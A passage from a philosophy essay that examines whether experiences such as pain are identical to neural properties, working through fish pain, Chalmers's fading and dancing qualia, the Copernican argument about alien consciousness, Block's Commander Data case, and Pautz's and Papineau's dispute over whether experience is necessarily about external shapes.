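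Some researchers reply that fish may produce pain with different brain structures than humans do. When Brian Key published a version of the argument that fish don't feel pain because they lack a neocortex in 2016, eight of the forty commentaries on it gave this reply. One compared the neocortex to feathers, which birds need in order to fly but bats don't.

Michel thinks that this reply proves too much. In the nineteenth century, physiologists found that if they put acid on the thigh of a decapitated frog, it tried to rub the acid off with the foot on the same side. If they cut off that foot, the frog tried with the stump, seemed to hesitate, and then used the other foot. Some concluded that a spinal cord can be conscious, while others said that consciousness requires a brain. But if fish can feel pain without a neocortex, the same reasoning would suggest that frogs can feel pain without a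 brain, and perhaps that even a single-celled paramecium can feel pain, since it backs away from acid.

Most of us would say that pain can have different bases in different animals, but only in animals with brains. Michel argues that nobody can justify this limit, or any other, without arguing in a circle:

1. To separate plausible realizations of pain from implausible ones, we need a condition that every creature in pain must meet.
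2. To test a proposed condition, we have to check whether all creatures that feel pain meet it.
3. We can check this only if we already know which creatures feel pain.
4. But we don't know this, because it is what we are trying to find out.

Step 2 is stricter than it needs to be. Scientists accept many general claims without checking every kind of case, because the claims explain the cases they can check. If we found a neural property that explained every known difference in human pain, we would have some reason to expect pain in any fish that had it. Michel can accept this, since he allows that we might find conditions that are *sufficient* for an animal to be conscious. But if a fish lacks the property, we can conclude that it feels no pain only if pain can't have another basis, which is what the two sides disagree about. So his argument still works against anyone who uses human brains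 to find out what pain requires in all creatures.

This means the identity theorist can't cite the fish's lack of a neocortex as proof that it doesn't feel pain, and her critic can't cite the fish as an animal that feels pain without one. Michel agrees with Polger and Shapiro that without actual examples of multiple realization, we should be cautious about claiming that it is possible.

Some people who think that fish may feel pain don't claim that it is the *same* pain as ours. Seth, one of the eight commentators, thought it reasonable that fish pain might have a different physical basis from human pain because, in his view, fish pain, if it exists, probably feels different from ours and is less differentiated. An identity theorist would expect pains that feel different to have different physical bases.

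### Comparing feelings across species

We can test whether something is a corkscrew by trying to remove a cork with it. Michel thinks pain is harder to identify because we define it mainly by how it feels and don't agree on what the feeling does. He contrasts it with nociception, the unconscious detection of damage, which we define by its causes and effects. If we had a functional definition of pain, we could look for that function in fish. We would then have to show that fish perform it without a neocortex and that headless frogs don't.

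The same difficulty affects Polger and Shapiro's third criterion. We know which features of a corkscrew matter because we know what a corkscrew is for. To apply the criterion to an experience, we would have to know which features of a brain state make it that experience. A functionalist will point to its causes and effects, and a biological theorist will point to its biology. They can therefore agree about every fact of an animal's anatomy and still disagree about whether the animal has a different realization of our pain.

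You can often tell whether two of your own experiences feel the same. If a doctor asks whether today's headache is like last week's, you compare the one you have with the one you remember. This method can go wrong even when memory isn't a problem. You might be unable to tell color patch A from B, or B from C, and still see that A is different from C. If each patch looks the same every time you see it, at least one of the first two pairs must look slightly different to you, even though you noticed no difference. The method is still good enough for telling an ache from an itch.

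Directly comparing experiences doesn't work between species because nobody has both experiences. Michel says that we couldn't discover that fish feel pain without turning into a fish, but to compare the two kinds of pain, we would also have to remember what human pain was like. A fish that could remember and compare them would have a very unusual brain for a fish. The half-rewired ferret could compare its two kinds of input because both were in one animal, but even then the researchers learned only which of two familiar things the new light resembled more.

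Behavior gives us some indirect evidence. Researchers can test which colors or smells an animal treats as alike. If it treats two colors as alike that look very different to us, that can be a strong reason to think it doesn't experience them as we do. But if it sorts all colors exactly as we do, that is only a weak reason to think they look the same to it. Two animals could sort colors the same way and still experience them differently, just as two maps can show the same borders and use different colors for the countries.

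We can't directly compare two people's pains, yet we assume that they are often alike. We can assume this without deciding between functionalism and the identity theory, because two people usually have similar brains as well as similar reactions to injury. An octopus's brain is very different from ours, so we have to decide how much weight to give to similar brains and how much to similar reactions. In 2021 Robyn Crook reported that octopuses avoid a place where they spent time after an injection of acid, and come to prefer a place where she numbed the injured arm. This suggests that the injection feels bad to them, but it doesn't show whether it feels like a burn, a cramp or something no human has ever felt.

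If the acid feels bad to the octopus in any way at all, the identity theorist still needs a biological property for the broader kind of pain that you and the octopus share. Following Bechtel and Mundale, she should look for a coarse one. The sodium channels that local anesthetics block in both of you won't do, because neurons that have nothing to do with pain have them too. It is easier to describe what your states have in common by their effects, since both make an animal protect the injury, avoid the place where it happened and seek relief, but that is a functionalist's description. The identity theorist can say that there is also a shared neural property that nobody has discovered, or that an octopus's bad feelings and yours are no more alike than a bad smell and a bad headache. She has no direct evidence for either claim, though her critic also lacks direct evidence that the octopus feels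 anything like what you feel.

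## Silicon brains and aliens as possible cases

An identity theorist must deny that a silicon system could have your experiences. In 1996 David Chalmers gave two arguments that this denial has unacceptable consequences.

### Fading qualia

Two systems have the same fine-grained functional organization if their parts affect one another in the same pattern, described in enough detail to determine everything the systems can do. According to Chalmers, any two such systems that our laws of nature permit have exactly the same experiences when in corresponding states. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that this principle doesn't imply that anything without neurons could have our organization, and that it doesn't cover systems that could exist only under different laws.

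The argument is named after "qualia", the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experiences. Dave is watching a loud, colorful basketball game. Robot has the same functional organization as Dave and is in the corresponding states, but is made of silicon chips. Suppose that Robot experiences nothing.

1. Surgeons replace one of Dave's neurons with a chip that responds to every input just as the neuron did. They continue, one neuron at a time, until they have a system like Robot.
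2. The organization never changes, so every system in the series behaves as Dave does. Each one says that the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow.
3. Dave has a vivid experience and Robot has none, so along the way the experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing a single neuron takes someone from a vivid experience to nothing. Chalmers objects that this would be a break in the laws of nature unlike any we know of, and that it would be arbitrary for the break to come at one neuron rather than another.
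5. If it fades, then Joe, who is halfway along the series, sees a tepid pink where Dave sees bright red, and hears a distant rumble instead of a roaring crowd. Yet Joe sincerely says that everything is bright and loud.
6. Chalmers finds it very implausible that a rational being with nothing wrong with him could be so mistaken about his own experiences. He concludes that the experience neither vanishes nor fades, so Robot is conscious after all.

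The chips would make Joe say the same things whatever he experienced, so what he says is not evidence that his experience is vivid. The argument depends instead on the assumption that a rational subject with no malfunction can't be thoroughly wrong about what her experiences are like. Chalmers also assumes that noticing something about your experience is a cognitive process, which your functional organization determines. Otherwise Joe might notice the fading and be unable to tell anyone.

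Block has replied that Joe does malfunction, because his introspection goes wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because he functions exactly as Dave does, but judging health by functional organization alone already assumes that the material doesn't matter. People can be badly wrong about their experiences. In Anton syndrome, patients who are blind from damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. But they can't find their way around by sight, so other people can tell that something is wrong, whereas nobody could tell this about Joe.

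In reply to Lewis, the identity theorist already had to accept that someone could be completely convinced she was in agony and be wrong. Joe's case makes this consequence more vivid but doesn't add a new one.

### Dancing qualia

Chalmers's second argument targets the possibility that Robot is conscious but has different experiences from Dave's. Suppose a silicon duplicate of you sees blue where you see red. Somewhere in the series between you and the duplicate, there must be two systems that differ in only a small part of the brain, perhaps a tenth, but whose color experiences differ noticeably. Imagine you are one of these systems. Surgeons install the other system's version of that part in your head as a backup circuit, with a switch that connects one circuit or the other to the rest of your brain.

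You look at a tomato while someone flips the switch back and forth. Your experience "dances" between red and blue, but the two circuits affect the rest of your brain in exactly the same way, so you never notice and would deny that anything had changed. Chalmers thinks this is too strange to be true.

This argument assumes that an attentive person would notice a large change in her experience. Noticing a change involves memory as well as introspection, because you have to compare how the tomato looks now with how it looked a moment ago. The identity theorist can say that this comparison goes wrong whenever someone flips the switch, since the new circuit leads you to judge that the color is the same as before. The theorist then has to accept that a person can be wrong about a change in her experience as well as about a single experience. According to Mogensen, Chalmers once thought that a modified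 version of this argument made the stronger case that Robot is conscious, but he now prefers the fading argument.

### Could it be vague whether Joe is conscious?

Mogensen's reply to the fading argument doesn't require Joe to be mistaken about his experience. Call Dave's whole experience E, and suppose that E is N, a pattern of brain activity that binds together many groups of neurons. As surgeons put in the chips, the pattern of signals stays the same, but whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity becomes less and less clear. The word "brain" is vague, and presumably there is no exact minimum number of neurons that something must have to count as one.

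At the start of the series, the subject definitely has E. In the middle, it is indeterminate whether he has E, and he definitely has no other experience. By the end, he definitely has no experience at all. He never definitely has a faded experience that he mistakes for a vivid one.

Philosophers have worked out theories of vagueness that allow this. According to supervaluationism, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Suppose, to simplify, that there are only three acceptable ways of making "brain" precise, which require at least 30%, 50% or 70% of the parts to be neurons. "This subject has E" is then true of someone with 80% neurons. For someone with 60%, it is neither true nor false, but it is closer to being true than it is for someone with 40%, because it is true on two of the three ways instead of one. It is not true of any particular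 neuron that replacing it ended the experience.

A supervaluationist must still accept that there is *some* neuron whose replacement ended Joe's experience, because each way of making "brain" precise puts the boundary somewhere. Epistemicists think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover, so on their view a rich experience could vanish when a surgeon replaces one neuron. Mogensen therefore also argues that this wouldn't be absurd. If you write "Kim is wearing brightly coloured yellow socks" over and over, pressing less hard each time, the writing fades, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow as long as the sentence can be read. In the same way, replacing neurons might wear away the basis of Joe's experience without making the world look any dimmer to him.

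The order of replacement creates a further problem. Suppose the surgeons first replace only the neurons that carry visual information. If E is a pattern of brain activity, you might expect Joe to lose his visual experience and keep the rest. He would still say that he could see, so he would be badly wrong about his experiences after all. To avoid this result, Mogensen needs what he calls neural holism, the view that the parts of the pattern that go with seeing or hearing are conscious only because they belong to a larger pattern of brain activity. When it is indeterminate whether the larger pattern is brain activity, it is indeterminate whether Joe has any of his experiences.

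This doesn't imply that people with damage to the visual cortex have no experiences. Their remaining neurons form a whole pattern that lacks visual information, whereas in Joe the chips still supply that information. But suppose Joe also has a sore foot, and the surgeons haven't touched the neurons that register it. According to neural holism, replacing neurons involved in sight could make it indeterminate whether his foot hurts. Mogensen says he goes back and forth about whether to believe neural holism, though he is confident that consciousness has vague boundaries. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, reject even the claim about vague boundaries, since it seems that either there is something it is like to be Joe or there isn't.

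An identity theorist who rejects holism can also reply by appealing to a theory such as Victor Lamme's, on which local activity at the back of the brain can be enough for a visual experience. This activity need not involve the areas further forward that we use to judge what we are experiencing, so even healthy people could have experiences that differ from their judgments about them. If so, we have less reason to think that Joe couldn't be mistaken about his experiences.

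### Whether anything could replace a neuron

So far we have assumed that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Rosa Cao argued in 2022 that a part with all of a neuron's effects might have to be very similar to a neuron. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel find this argument convincing, as well as similar ones by Godfrey-Smith and Block.

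The chip would have to do more than send the right signal when other cells signal to it. The time a signal takes depends on the lengths of a neuron's branches, and small differences in timing can have large effects later. A neuron's membrane has tens of thousands of ion channels, which respond to different chemicals. The neuron also reacts to nitric oxide, to the blood supply and to the glial cells that support it. Many of the resulting changes build up inside the cell long before they affect when it fires. The chip would therefore need internal states that change as the cell's do, and it would have to exchange chemicals with neighboring neurons until the surgeons replaced them too.

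If no chip could do all this, Robot is impossible under our laws of nature, and Chalmers's principle doesn't apply to him. This would protect the biological requirement from the fading argument. It would help the identity theorist less, because the identity theorist's claim also covers cases that are possible only under other laws. It wouldn't refute functionalism, since a functionalist can hold a tethering view.

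A defender of the fading argument can also question whether the match has to be perfect. Your neurons never behave exactly the same way from one day to the next, and you don't lose your experiences when the timing of a few signals changes. Joe might go on calling the uniforms bright even with chips that ignored most of the chemistry. Nobody knows how much detail a chip could leave out before he stopped making sense. If a chip had to keep nearly all of the chemistry, Cao's objection would work against this looser version of the argument too.

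### The Copernican argument

Pober and Schwitzgebel think that the debate about replacing neurons has been too narrow. Even if nothing without neurons could have a mind exactly like ours, beings with very different minds might have experiences of their own. The two philosophers assume that whatever is conscious is physical, and argue as follows:

1. Over its whole history, the observable universe contains at least a thousand behaviorally sophisticated species.
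2. These species are made of substantially different materials.
3. Some of the species made of substantially different materials are conscious.

A species is behaviorally sophisticated if its members can pursue goals, communicate and cooperate in complex ways, whatever goes on inside them. In one survey, scientists' median estimate was more than one technological civilization per galaxy over the galaxy's lifetime, though some astrobiologists think ours may be the only one in the universe. There are about a trillion galaxies, so even one civilization per billion galaxies would make about a thousand, which is enough for the first premise.

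The evidence for the second premise comes from chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from a standard set of 20 amino acids. The same few elements would allow about 10^54 other sets, and researchers have found thousands that are as good as ours in certain respects. Life elsewhere might also use different elements. Silicon forms many more stable compounds in sulfuric acid than in water, and sulfuric acid is found in the clouds of Venus. Organisms living in sulfuric acid might use a lot of silicon, though probably still attached to a carbon framework.

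To defend the third premise, Pober and Schwitzgebel borrow a principle from cosmology. Cosmologists assume, until they have evidence to the contrary, that we are not in a favored place in the universe. Pober and Schwitzgebel similarly assume that we are not specially privileged with respect to consciousness among behaviorally sophisticated beings. If only 2% of behaviorally sophisticated species were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to be among them. If 20% were, we would be less lucky, and there would be at least 200 conscious species. Pober and Schwitzgebel think it unlikely that all of them would share our chemistry. We would expect species without consciousness to be worse at something, and we have no reason to think that every other chemistry would make a species worse at anything relevant.

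One objection to the appeal to luck is that anyone who asks why she is lucky enough to be conscious is already conscious, so she would belong to a conscious species however rare such species were. Similarly, you can't infer that most planets are habitable from living on one that is. Pober and Schwitzgebel can reply that we know why most planets are uninhabitable, but know of nothing about other chemistries that would prevent experience. That reply is reasonable, but the argument then depends on our having no reason to think our chemistry is special, and a biological theorist may believe there is such a reason.

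Even if the argument succeeds, it refutes the biological requirement only if that requirement means that experience depends on neurons or on the chemistry of life on Earth, because the aliens in the argument evolved and are presumably alive. The argument also doesn't show that an alien could feel exactly the pain you feel, since Pober and Schwitzgebel allow that experiences like ours may need a biology like ours.

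But the identity theorist still needs a biological property to match the very broad property of having some experience or other. Humans would have to share this property with all conscious aliens and lose it under general anesthesia. If some of those aliens have nothing like neurons, the property can't be neural, and nobody has proposed a good candidate.

The two philosophers disagree about what follows for computer chips. Pober thinks we should assume that a material can't support consciousness until we have a reason to think it can, and that their argument provides no such reason for the chips we have now. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we give up the idea that consciousness requires our own chemistry, anyone who excludes silicon chips needs to give an argument for doing so.

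### Block's harder problem

If engineers built a silicon being that behaved like us, we could take it apart and test it for as long as we liked, but Block (2002) argues in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* that we have no idea what evidence would show whether it was conscious.

Block's example is Commander Data, an android from *Star Trek*. Block stipulates that Data's states have all the causes and effects that common sense attributes to ours. They are otherwise as different from ours as this allows, and the mechanisms behind them have no more in common with our brains than a toaster does. Data also isn't run by any part that is itself a functional duplicate of a person. Since Data matches us only in ways that common sense recognizes, Cao's objection doesn't show that he is impossible.

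Data's behavior is a reason to think that he is conscious, but further discoveries could undermine it. If his "pain" turned out to be the same physical state that regulates the pituitary gland in us, a process we never feel, we would have much less reason to think that it hurt. Block rules out such discoveries by stipulation. The remaining reason for doubt is that Data is made of different material from us, and Block doesn't think this justifies believing that he has no experiences. So we have no good ground for concluding that Data is conscious or that he isn't, and we can't even describe what such a ground would be.

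Brian McLaughlin replied that we should conclude that Data is not conscious. He argued that when other people act as we do, their behavior is evidence that they are physically like us, and that this likeness is our real reason for thinking they are conscious. We believe that human babies feel things, although they function very differently from adults, but a robot that functioned just like a baby would give us little reason to think it felt anything. Block agrees that physical likeness is important evidence, but he thinks that behavior also counts. Similar behavior suggests a similar cause, which might be experience itself even if Data's mechanisms are nothing like ours.

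We can't settle whether Data is conscious by testing him against the laws that our own experiences obey, such as Stevens's law, which relates the strength of a stimulus to how strong it feels. If his reports didn't fit the law, he might have no experiences, or the law might describe human nervous systems rather than experience in general. To find out which, we would already have to know whether beings like Data are conscious. Connecting your brain to his wouldn't settle the matter either, because if you seemed to see through his eyes, your own brain might be supplying whatever his lacked.

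Suppose we found out that Data did have experiences like ours. A physicalist could say that an experience is the property of having either our mechanism or his. Block replies that we accept an identity because it explains things we couldn't otherwise explain. For example, identifying ice with a lattice of H2O molecules explains why ice floats. Water freezes by forming a lattice, while molten glass hardens without one. We could define "freezing" as either process, but we don't, because two separate explanations are better than one that merely lists both. Identifying an experience with a list of unlike mechanisms would be no more useful.

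The physicalist could instead identify an experience with its commonsense causal role, which we share with Data. But if psychologists discovered that pain makes sounds seem higher, this identity wouldn't explain why, because that effect isn't part of the role. Block claims only that we could have no good reason to believe either identity. One of them might still be true, so a physicalist can't conclude that Data has no experiences.

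### Whether there is an answer to find

Hartry Field and Papineau suggested to Block that the question of whether Data is conscious may have no answer. In *Theories of Consciousness*, Papineau says that pain and other particular kinds of experience are physical properties, and he counts causal roles as physical. But he argues that our concept of consciousness in general is too vague to apply to creatures very different from us.

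If all the states we notice in ourselves involve oscillations in the sensory cortex at 35 to 75 cycles per second, and also share a certain representational role, should we expect consciousness wherever we find the oscillations or wherever we find the role? People knew that water was wet and colorless before they knew about H2O, so chemists knew what they had to explain. We have no similar idea of what consciousness does, so our concept of it doesn't settle which of the two to look for. Papineau suspects that even "pain" is somewhat vague. He thinks cows definitely feel pain, but that it may be indeterminate whether lobsters do, and even more so whether aliens and future machines do.

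Papineau's view also affects the tomato example. Every time you have had R, your brain has had N, and N has played its usual role. He holds that when you think about an experience by attending to it, you refer to it directly, without describing it. If so, no description settles whether "R" refers to the neural property or to the role. "R is N" might then be neither true nor false, and there might be no fact about whether a silicon duplicate has R.

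Block accepts that consciousness may have borderline cases, perhaps including fish, but he denies that Data is one just because we don't know whether he is conscious. When a word is indeterminate, we can settle the matter by deciding how to use it, as we could if we weren't sure whether to count heavy water as water. But if we decided to use "conscious" only for beings with brains like ours, we could still ask whether Data's state feels the same as ours, so the decision wouldn't answer our question. Papineau could reply that "feels the same" is vague in the same way. It doesn't seem vague when you think about your own pain, but your own pain is a clear case whether the word picks out the role or the neural state.

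In *The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness*, Pautz (2017) also starts from cases with several candidate physical properties, but he draws the opposite conclusion. When Mary smells spilled perfume, the quality she notices could be a chemical property of the air or a property of her brain. Pautz thinks it is obvious that she is thinking about one definite quality. If physicalists can't explain what makes it one of these properties rather than another, he counts this against physicalist reduction rather than against the definiteness of her thought.

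The problem is worse when the candidates are almost the same. Pautz imagines a planet where every black rock has a red rock inside it, and the two colors always change together. When Mary looks at a rock, both colors help cause her brain state, so she is related to both in nearly the same physical way, yet she is conscious only of the black. If being conscious of a color were one of these physical relations, her relation to the red she can't see would be almost exactly like being conscious of it. Pautz compares this to telling a friend that you are in a state that is nearly identical to this morning's headache but isn't an experience at all.

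His target is tracking representationalism, but Mogensen's identity theorist has a similar problem. Suppose E requires at least half of Joe's parts to be neurons. If Joe were one neuron short of half, he would be in a state almost exactly like E and yet have no experience. If E has no exact minimum, many nearly identical properties could each be E, and it will be indeterminate which one is. Papineau could accept this indeterminacy, but Pautz could not.

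Functionalists face the same problem if they identify E with a causal role, because there are also many nearly identical roles. Pautz's argument therefore gives us no reason to think that a silicon system could have our experiences. If the argument works against neural states as well as tracking relations, the identity theory is false even if only things with neurons have ever felt anything.

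## The argument that visual experience is necessarily about external shapes

When you have R, it seems to you that something round is in front of you. An identity theorist doesn't need to find anything round in your brain because, as Smart and Place argued, an experience of an orange after-image isn't itself orange. But Pautz raises a related problem. He argues that R is necessarily an experience *of* a round thing, whereas the same pattern of firing could have occurred in a brain that had nothing to do with round things. Pautz accepts that the brain shapes our experiences, and in *Experiences Are Representations* he agrees that the view of Block, McLaughlin and Papineau, on which experiences are inner states, fits the evidence about color and smell. He objects that it can't account for the way experiences are directed at things outside us.

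### Leibniz's Law

According to Leibniz's Law, if *a* is the same thing as *b*, then whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*. If the burglar is left-handed and the butler isn't, the butler isn't the burglar. Pautz applies the law to properties. Let D be the property of having an experience as of a round thing. (The words "as of" allow for hallucinations, in which there may be no round thing.)

1. Necessarily, whoever has R has D.
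2. For any neural property N, something could have N without having D.
3. So R is not a neural property.

In symbols, where N is any neural property you like:

1. □∀x(Rx → Dx)
2. ◇∃x(Nx ∧ ¬Dx)
3. R ≠ N

The multiple realizability argument requires a possible creature that has R without N, such as an octopus or a silicon duplicate of you. A critic who uses the argument in this section can grant that no such creature is possible. She needs a possible creature that has N without D, which also lacks R if premise 1 is true. She doesn't have to start with an opinion about what the creature feels, because she first argues that nothing about it could make its state an experience as of a round thing, and concludes from this that it lacks R.

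We sometimes tell two things apart in this way even when they always occur together. Suppose a potter makes a lump of clay and a statue at the same moment and later destroys both at once. Many philosophers still count them as two things, because only the lump could have survived being squashed flat.

Older arguments against the identity theory also used Leibniz's Law. A typical one was that you can know you are in pain while knowing nothing about your brain, so your pain has a property that no brain state has. This reasoning fails because it would also show that water isn't H2O. Pautz's premises are about what R and N must be like, not about what anyone knows.

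In *Why Explain Visual Experience in Terms of Content?*, Pautz states the argument in terms of the property of having R while hallucinating. An identity theorist would identify this property with having N as the result of some malfunction. When you hallucinate a tomato, there is no real tomato for the roundness in your experience to come from, as someone might say there is when you see one.

### Matching, externality, grounding and justification

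The phrase "as of a round thing" needs explaining. Pautz's papers describe four properties that R seems to have necessarily, and any of them can replace D in the argument.

The simplest consideration is whether an experience matches the world. Suppose you hallucinate a tomato when only a rectangular table is in front of you. Your experience doesn't match the world. But if there happens to be a tomato on a white background just where you seem to see one, there is a clear sense in which your hallucination does match. According to Pautz, the experience of anyone who has R fully matches the world only if something round is present, meaning something with edges roughly equidistant from a common point.

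According to externality, anyone who has R seems to see a round thing at a certain place in relation to herself, whether or not anything round exists in her brain. Pautz calls the combination of externality and matching External Directedness.

Grounding is about belief. If an intelligent person who has never come across a round thing hallucinates a tomato for a while, she can then think "something is that way", and her thought is true only if something is round. Pautz claims that R necessarily gives this ability to anyone who can have beliefs. If dogs have no beliefs, a dog might have R without gaining the ability. R needn't be the only source of the ability, since blind people learn about round things by touch.

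An identity theorist might reply that the hallucination only lets the person have thoughts about her own experience, such as "my experience is that way". Pautz answers that such a thought would be true, because her experience has the quality she is thinking about. Yet it seems that anyone who hallucinates a tomato can also have false thoughts about what is in front of her.

Justification is the claim that R necessarily gives a person some reason to believe that something round is present, even if the belief is false. Some philosophers will doubt this because they think an experience supports a belief only if the experience is a reliable guide to the world. Pautz considers grounding more fundamental, because a person must be able to have a belief before she can have a reason for it.

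Pautz is careful not to claim too much. He rejects H. H. Price's view that whenever you seem to see a red, round thing, you are aware of something that really involves redness and roundness. He finds the view tempting, but in a hallucination that something would have to be a strange mental object or a property that nothing in view has. He also doesn't rely on the popular claim that we learn what our experiences are like only by attending to external things. Premise 1 also leaves open how to describe difficult cases, such as whether a tilted penny looks elliptical, or round and tilted, or both.

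### Why R is not like a sentence

A brain state can carry information about round things roughly as words do. The words "a round thing is present" are about round things because English speakers use them that way. If English had developed differently, the same words could have meant that a triangular thing was present, or meant nothing. If the brain state N is like those words, it is about round things only because of how it is connected with the world.

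Pautz thinks R could not be like this. He finds it plainly impossible that someone could have an experience exactly like yours of a stationary tomato and yet have an experience as of a triangular thing moving to the right.

That reaction calls for caution, because you might find it hard to separate R from roundness even if the connection were contingent. You have had experiences like R all your life, and round things have nearly always caused them. Similarly, a fluent reader of English can hardly look at the word "round" without thinking of its meaning, because she has used the word all her life. The comparison is imperfect, though. You can easily imagine the word "round" meaning something else as soon as you think about it, but thinking longer about R doesn't make it any easier to imagine R as an experience of a moving triangle.

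Pautz also trusts imagination more here than he does with inverted colors, where he doesn't accept it as a guide to what is possible. An identity theorist could say that our failing to conceive of something doesn't show that it is impossible either. Pautz doesn't claim certainty, but he thinks that reflection gives us a strong reason to accept premise 1, and that someone who rejects it needs a stronger reason against it.

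Some identity theorists accept premise 1. Block, who rejects the view that what an experience is like consists entirely in what it represents, has said that some visual experiences are "intrinsically" tied to contents such as that there is a circle there. He also describes a brain in a vat with your experiences as "tricked". Pautz thinks this is the right word and that only premise 1 explains why. If the brain's experience were not about anything, it would be like a depressed mood that isn't about anything in particular, and the brain would have nothing to be wrong about.

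### Twin Earth and Doubled Earth

Premise 1 is a claim about every possible case, so Pautz tests it on an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, where the tomatoes are ellipsoids. The inhabitants' visual systems differ from ours, so when they look at these tomatoes they have R, the experience we have when we look at round ones. According to premise 1, their experience is still as of a round thing.

A tracking representationalist can accept premise 1 and deny that the inhabitants have R. On her view, a state that ellipsoids normally cause is an experience as of an ellipsoid, so it isn't the experience we have. An identity theorist can't say this if the inhabitants have N. If she accepts premise 1, she has to say that they suffer from a mild illusion whenever they look at a tomato. (Chalmers would say that we do too, because he thinks nothing has the perfect roundness we experience.)

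A whole species could be wrong about the shape of its food, and the inhabitants could discover the mistake. If they measured a tomato in two directions with a ruler, they would find that it was wider one way than the other, although it looked equally wide both ways. We have discovered some of our own illusions with a ruler, such as the one in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends.

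In other cases, a ruler wouldn't help. Henri Poincaré imagined that everything, including his bed and his own body, grew a thousand times larger overnight, and said that he would notice nothing when he woke up. In *The spatial content of experience* (2010), Brad Thompson describes a Doubled Earth, where everything is twice as large as it is here. Suppose your tomato is 7 centimeters wide and your hand is 18 centimeters long. Your counterpart's tomato is 14 centimeters wide by our measure and her hand is 36 centimeters long, but her ruler is twice as long too, so she also gets 7 and 18.

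If your counterpart has R, it seems wrong to say that her tomato looks half as big to her as it really is, since she can pick it up, measure it and compare it with other things as successfully as you can. *The Phenomenal Representation of Size* reports that Thompson, Simon Prosser and Chalmers all conclude from such cases that our experiences, just in virtue of what they are like, represent certain ways of picking out sizes but not size itself.

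Doubled Earth is not a direct counterexample to premise 1, because a tomato that is twice as wide is just as round. An internalist could also say that your counterpart's experience differs from yours, since her brain is twice as large as yours and so not an exact copy. The case is still a reason to be cautious about premise 1, because it challenges a similar claim that might have seemed obvious, that R is necessarily as of something about 7 centimeters wide. If your counterpart has R and isn't mistaken, that claim is false, and R involves at most a relative size, such as being a little over a third as wide as your hand is long.

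A similar thought experiment applies to shape. Imagine a planet where everything is twice as long in the north-south direction as it would be here, so things stretch and shrink as they turn. The tomatoes there are ellipsoids by our standards. But a ruler held north to south stretches just as much as a tomato does, so the inhabitants' measurements agree with what they see. If they have R, then either they have an illusion that none of them could ever detect, or R is not necessarily about roundness in our geometrical sense.

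Pautz could accept the second description without giving up much. R might still be necessarily as of something that is equally wide in every direction by the viewer's own measures, a property that things outside the head have. In *Affordances and Phenomenal Character in Spatial Perception*, Prosser (2011) develops an account on which spatial experiences represent affordances, the opportunities for action that things offer to a creature. Your counterpart on Doubled Earth can close her hand around her tomato just as you can around yours. If R is necessarily as of something that you could grasp in a certain way, it is still necessarily about something other than the brain, and the argument works as long as R is necessarily as of some external property.

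The argument would work less well if we could say only that R matches the world when something present has whatever property normally causes R. R would then match ellipsoids on Twin Earth and round things here, so it would have no necessary connection with any particular shape. An identity theorist could accept this, because N has normal causes too. But if a computer fed signals to a brain in a vat, some state of the computer would be the normal cause of R in that brain, and the brain's experience would match the world after all. Papineau considers this account of matching in reply to another critic, and says that it isn't crazy for colors but is very odd for shapes.

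### Papineau's qualitative view

Papineau denies premise 1. In *The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience* (2021), he holds that sensory experiences are purely qualitative states of the people who have them, and that they represent things in the world only contingently, because of how they are connected with a person's surroundings. He accepts the comparison with marks on paper that Pautz rejects.

Papineau (2023), in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, explains the view by distinguishing two properties you have when you seem to see a yellow ball. The first is being in a certain inner state, which is the vehicle of representation and is "representationally dumb" in itself. The second is representing that a yellow ball is present. On this view, your experience is the inner state, and you have the second property only because states of that kind are suitably connected with yellow balls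 in your environment.

Papineau therefore agrees that *your* experience matches the world only if something round is present, but he denies that this would be true of everyone who had the same experience. A brain that formed by chance in empty space could have R, and R would represent nothing. The brain would also have states connected with its experiences as your beliefs are connected with yours, but these states wouldn't be about anything either. Pautz's claim about grounding covers only creatures that have beliefs, so this brain is not a counterexample to it. To reject that claim, Papineau also has to say that someone who has beliefs about other matters could acquire R and still be unable to think about roundness.

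Papineau argues that experiences seem to be directed at things because of their rich structure, even if they are not directed at anything by nature. When you watch a ball roll past, some features of your experience stay together as a group, which he calls a quasi-object. Following the philosopher Katalin Farkas, he adds that some elements of experience move as you do, while others don't and so appear independent of you. We then confuse the quasi-ball, which certainly exists whenever we have the experience, with a real ball, which may not. We make the same mistake with properties. When you see a yellow lemon, your experience involves a property that he writes as yellow\*, which is a property of you and not one that a lemon could have. In this notation, R would involve something like round\*, which is not a shape.

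This explains why we might think that experiences reach out to a world of objects. It also helps Papineau account for the intuition, which he shares, that a brain in a vat is mistaken. He thinks ordinary theories of representation can explain it in various ways, and more easily if the brain once had a body or is connected to a computer. If the brain formed by chance and was never connected to anything, he has to say that it isn't mistaken about what is in front of it.

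His main argument is about causes:

1. When someone has a conscious sensory property, this is a concrete fact with causes and effects.
2. When someone has a representational property, this is an abstract fact, which can't have causes or effects.
3. So conscious sensory properties are not representational properties.

Premise 2 of Papineau's argument rests on the idea that to represent something as round is to stand in a relation to an abstract object, such as the property of roundness or the proposition that something is round. He compares such objects with numbers. If three explosions cause three noises, the number 3 has no part in causing them. The cause is that there was an explosion, and another, and another.

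Pautz replies that it may be possible to represent something as round without standing in a relation to any abstract object, because there may be no such objects. Even if there are, he sees no reason why a relation to one couldn't be a cause. Many philosophers think that a property can have effects if physical properties ground it and the effects depend on it in the right way, and he thinks that representing something as round could meet these conditions. Papineau answers that he can't see what representing would be if it didn't involve a property, a proposition or something similar. He also says that no science has ever found a cause that consists in a relation to an abstract object, except where a thing simply has a property.

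Even if Papineau is right about causes, it doesn't follow that premise 1 of Pautz's argument is false. The three explosions necessarily stand in a certain relation to the number 3, although the number has no effects. In the same way, R could be a concrete state that makes you reach for a tomato and also necessarily represent something as round, even if the representing caused nothing. Papineau's argument would show that R isn't *identical* with a representational property, but not that R could occur without one. He can fairly ask what would explain the necessary connection. It is easy to explain for the explosions, because being three in number just is being countable as three, but nobody has an equally easy explanation for R.

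### The dispute over the spatial claim

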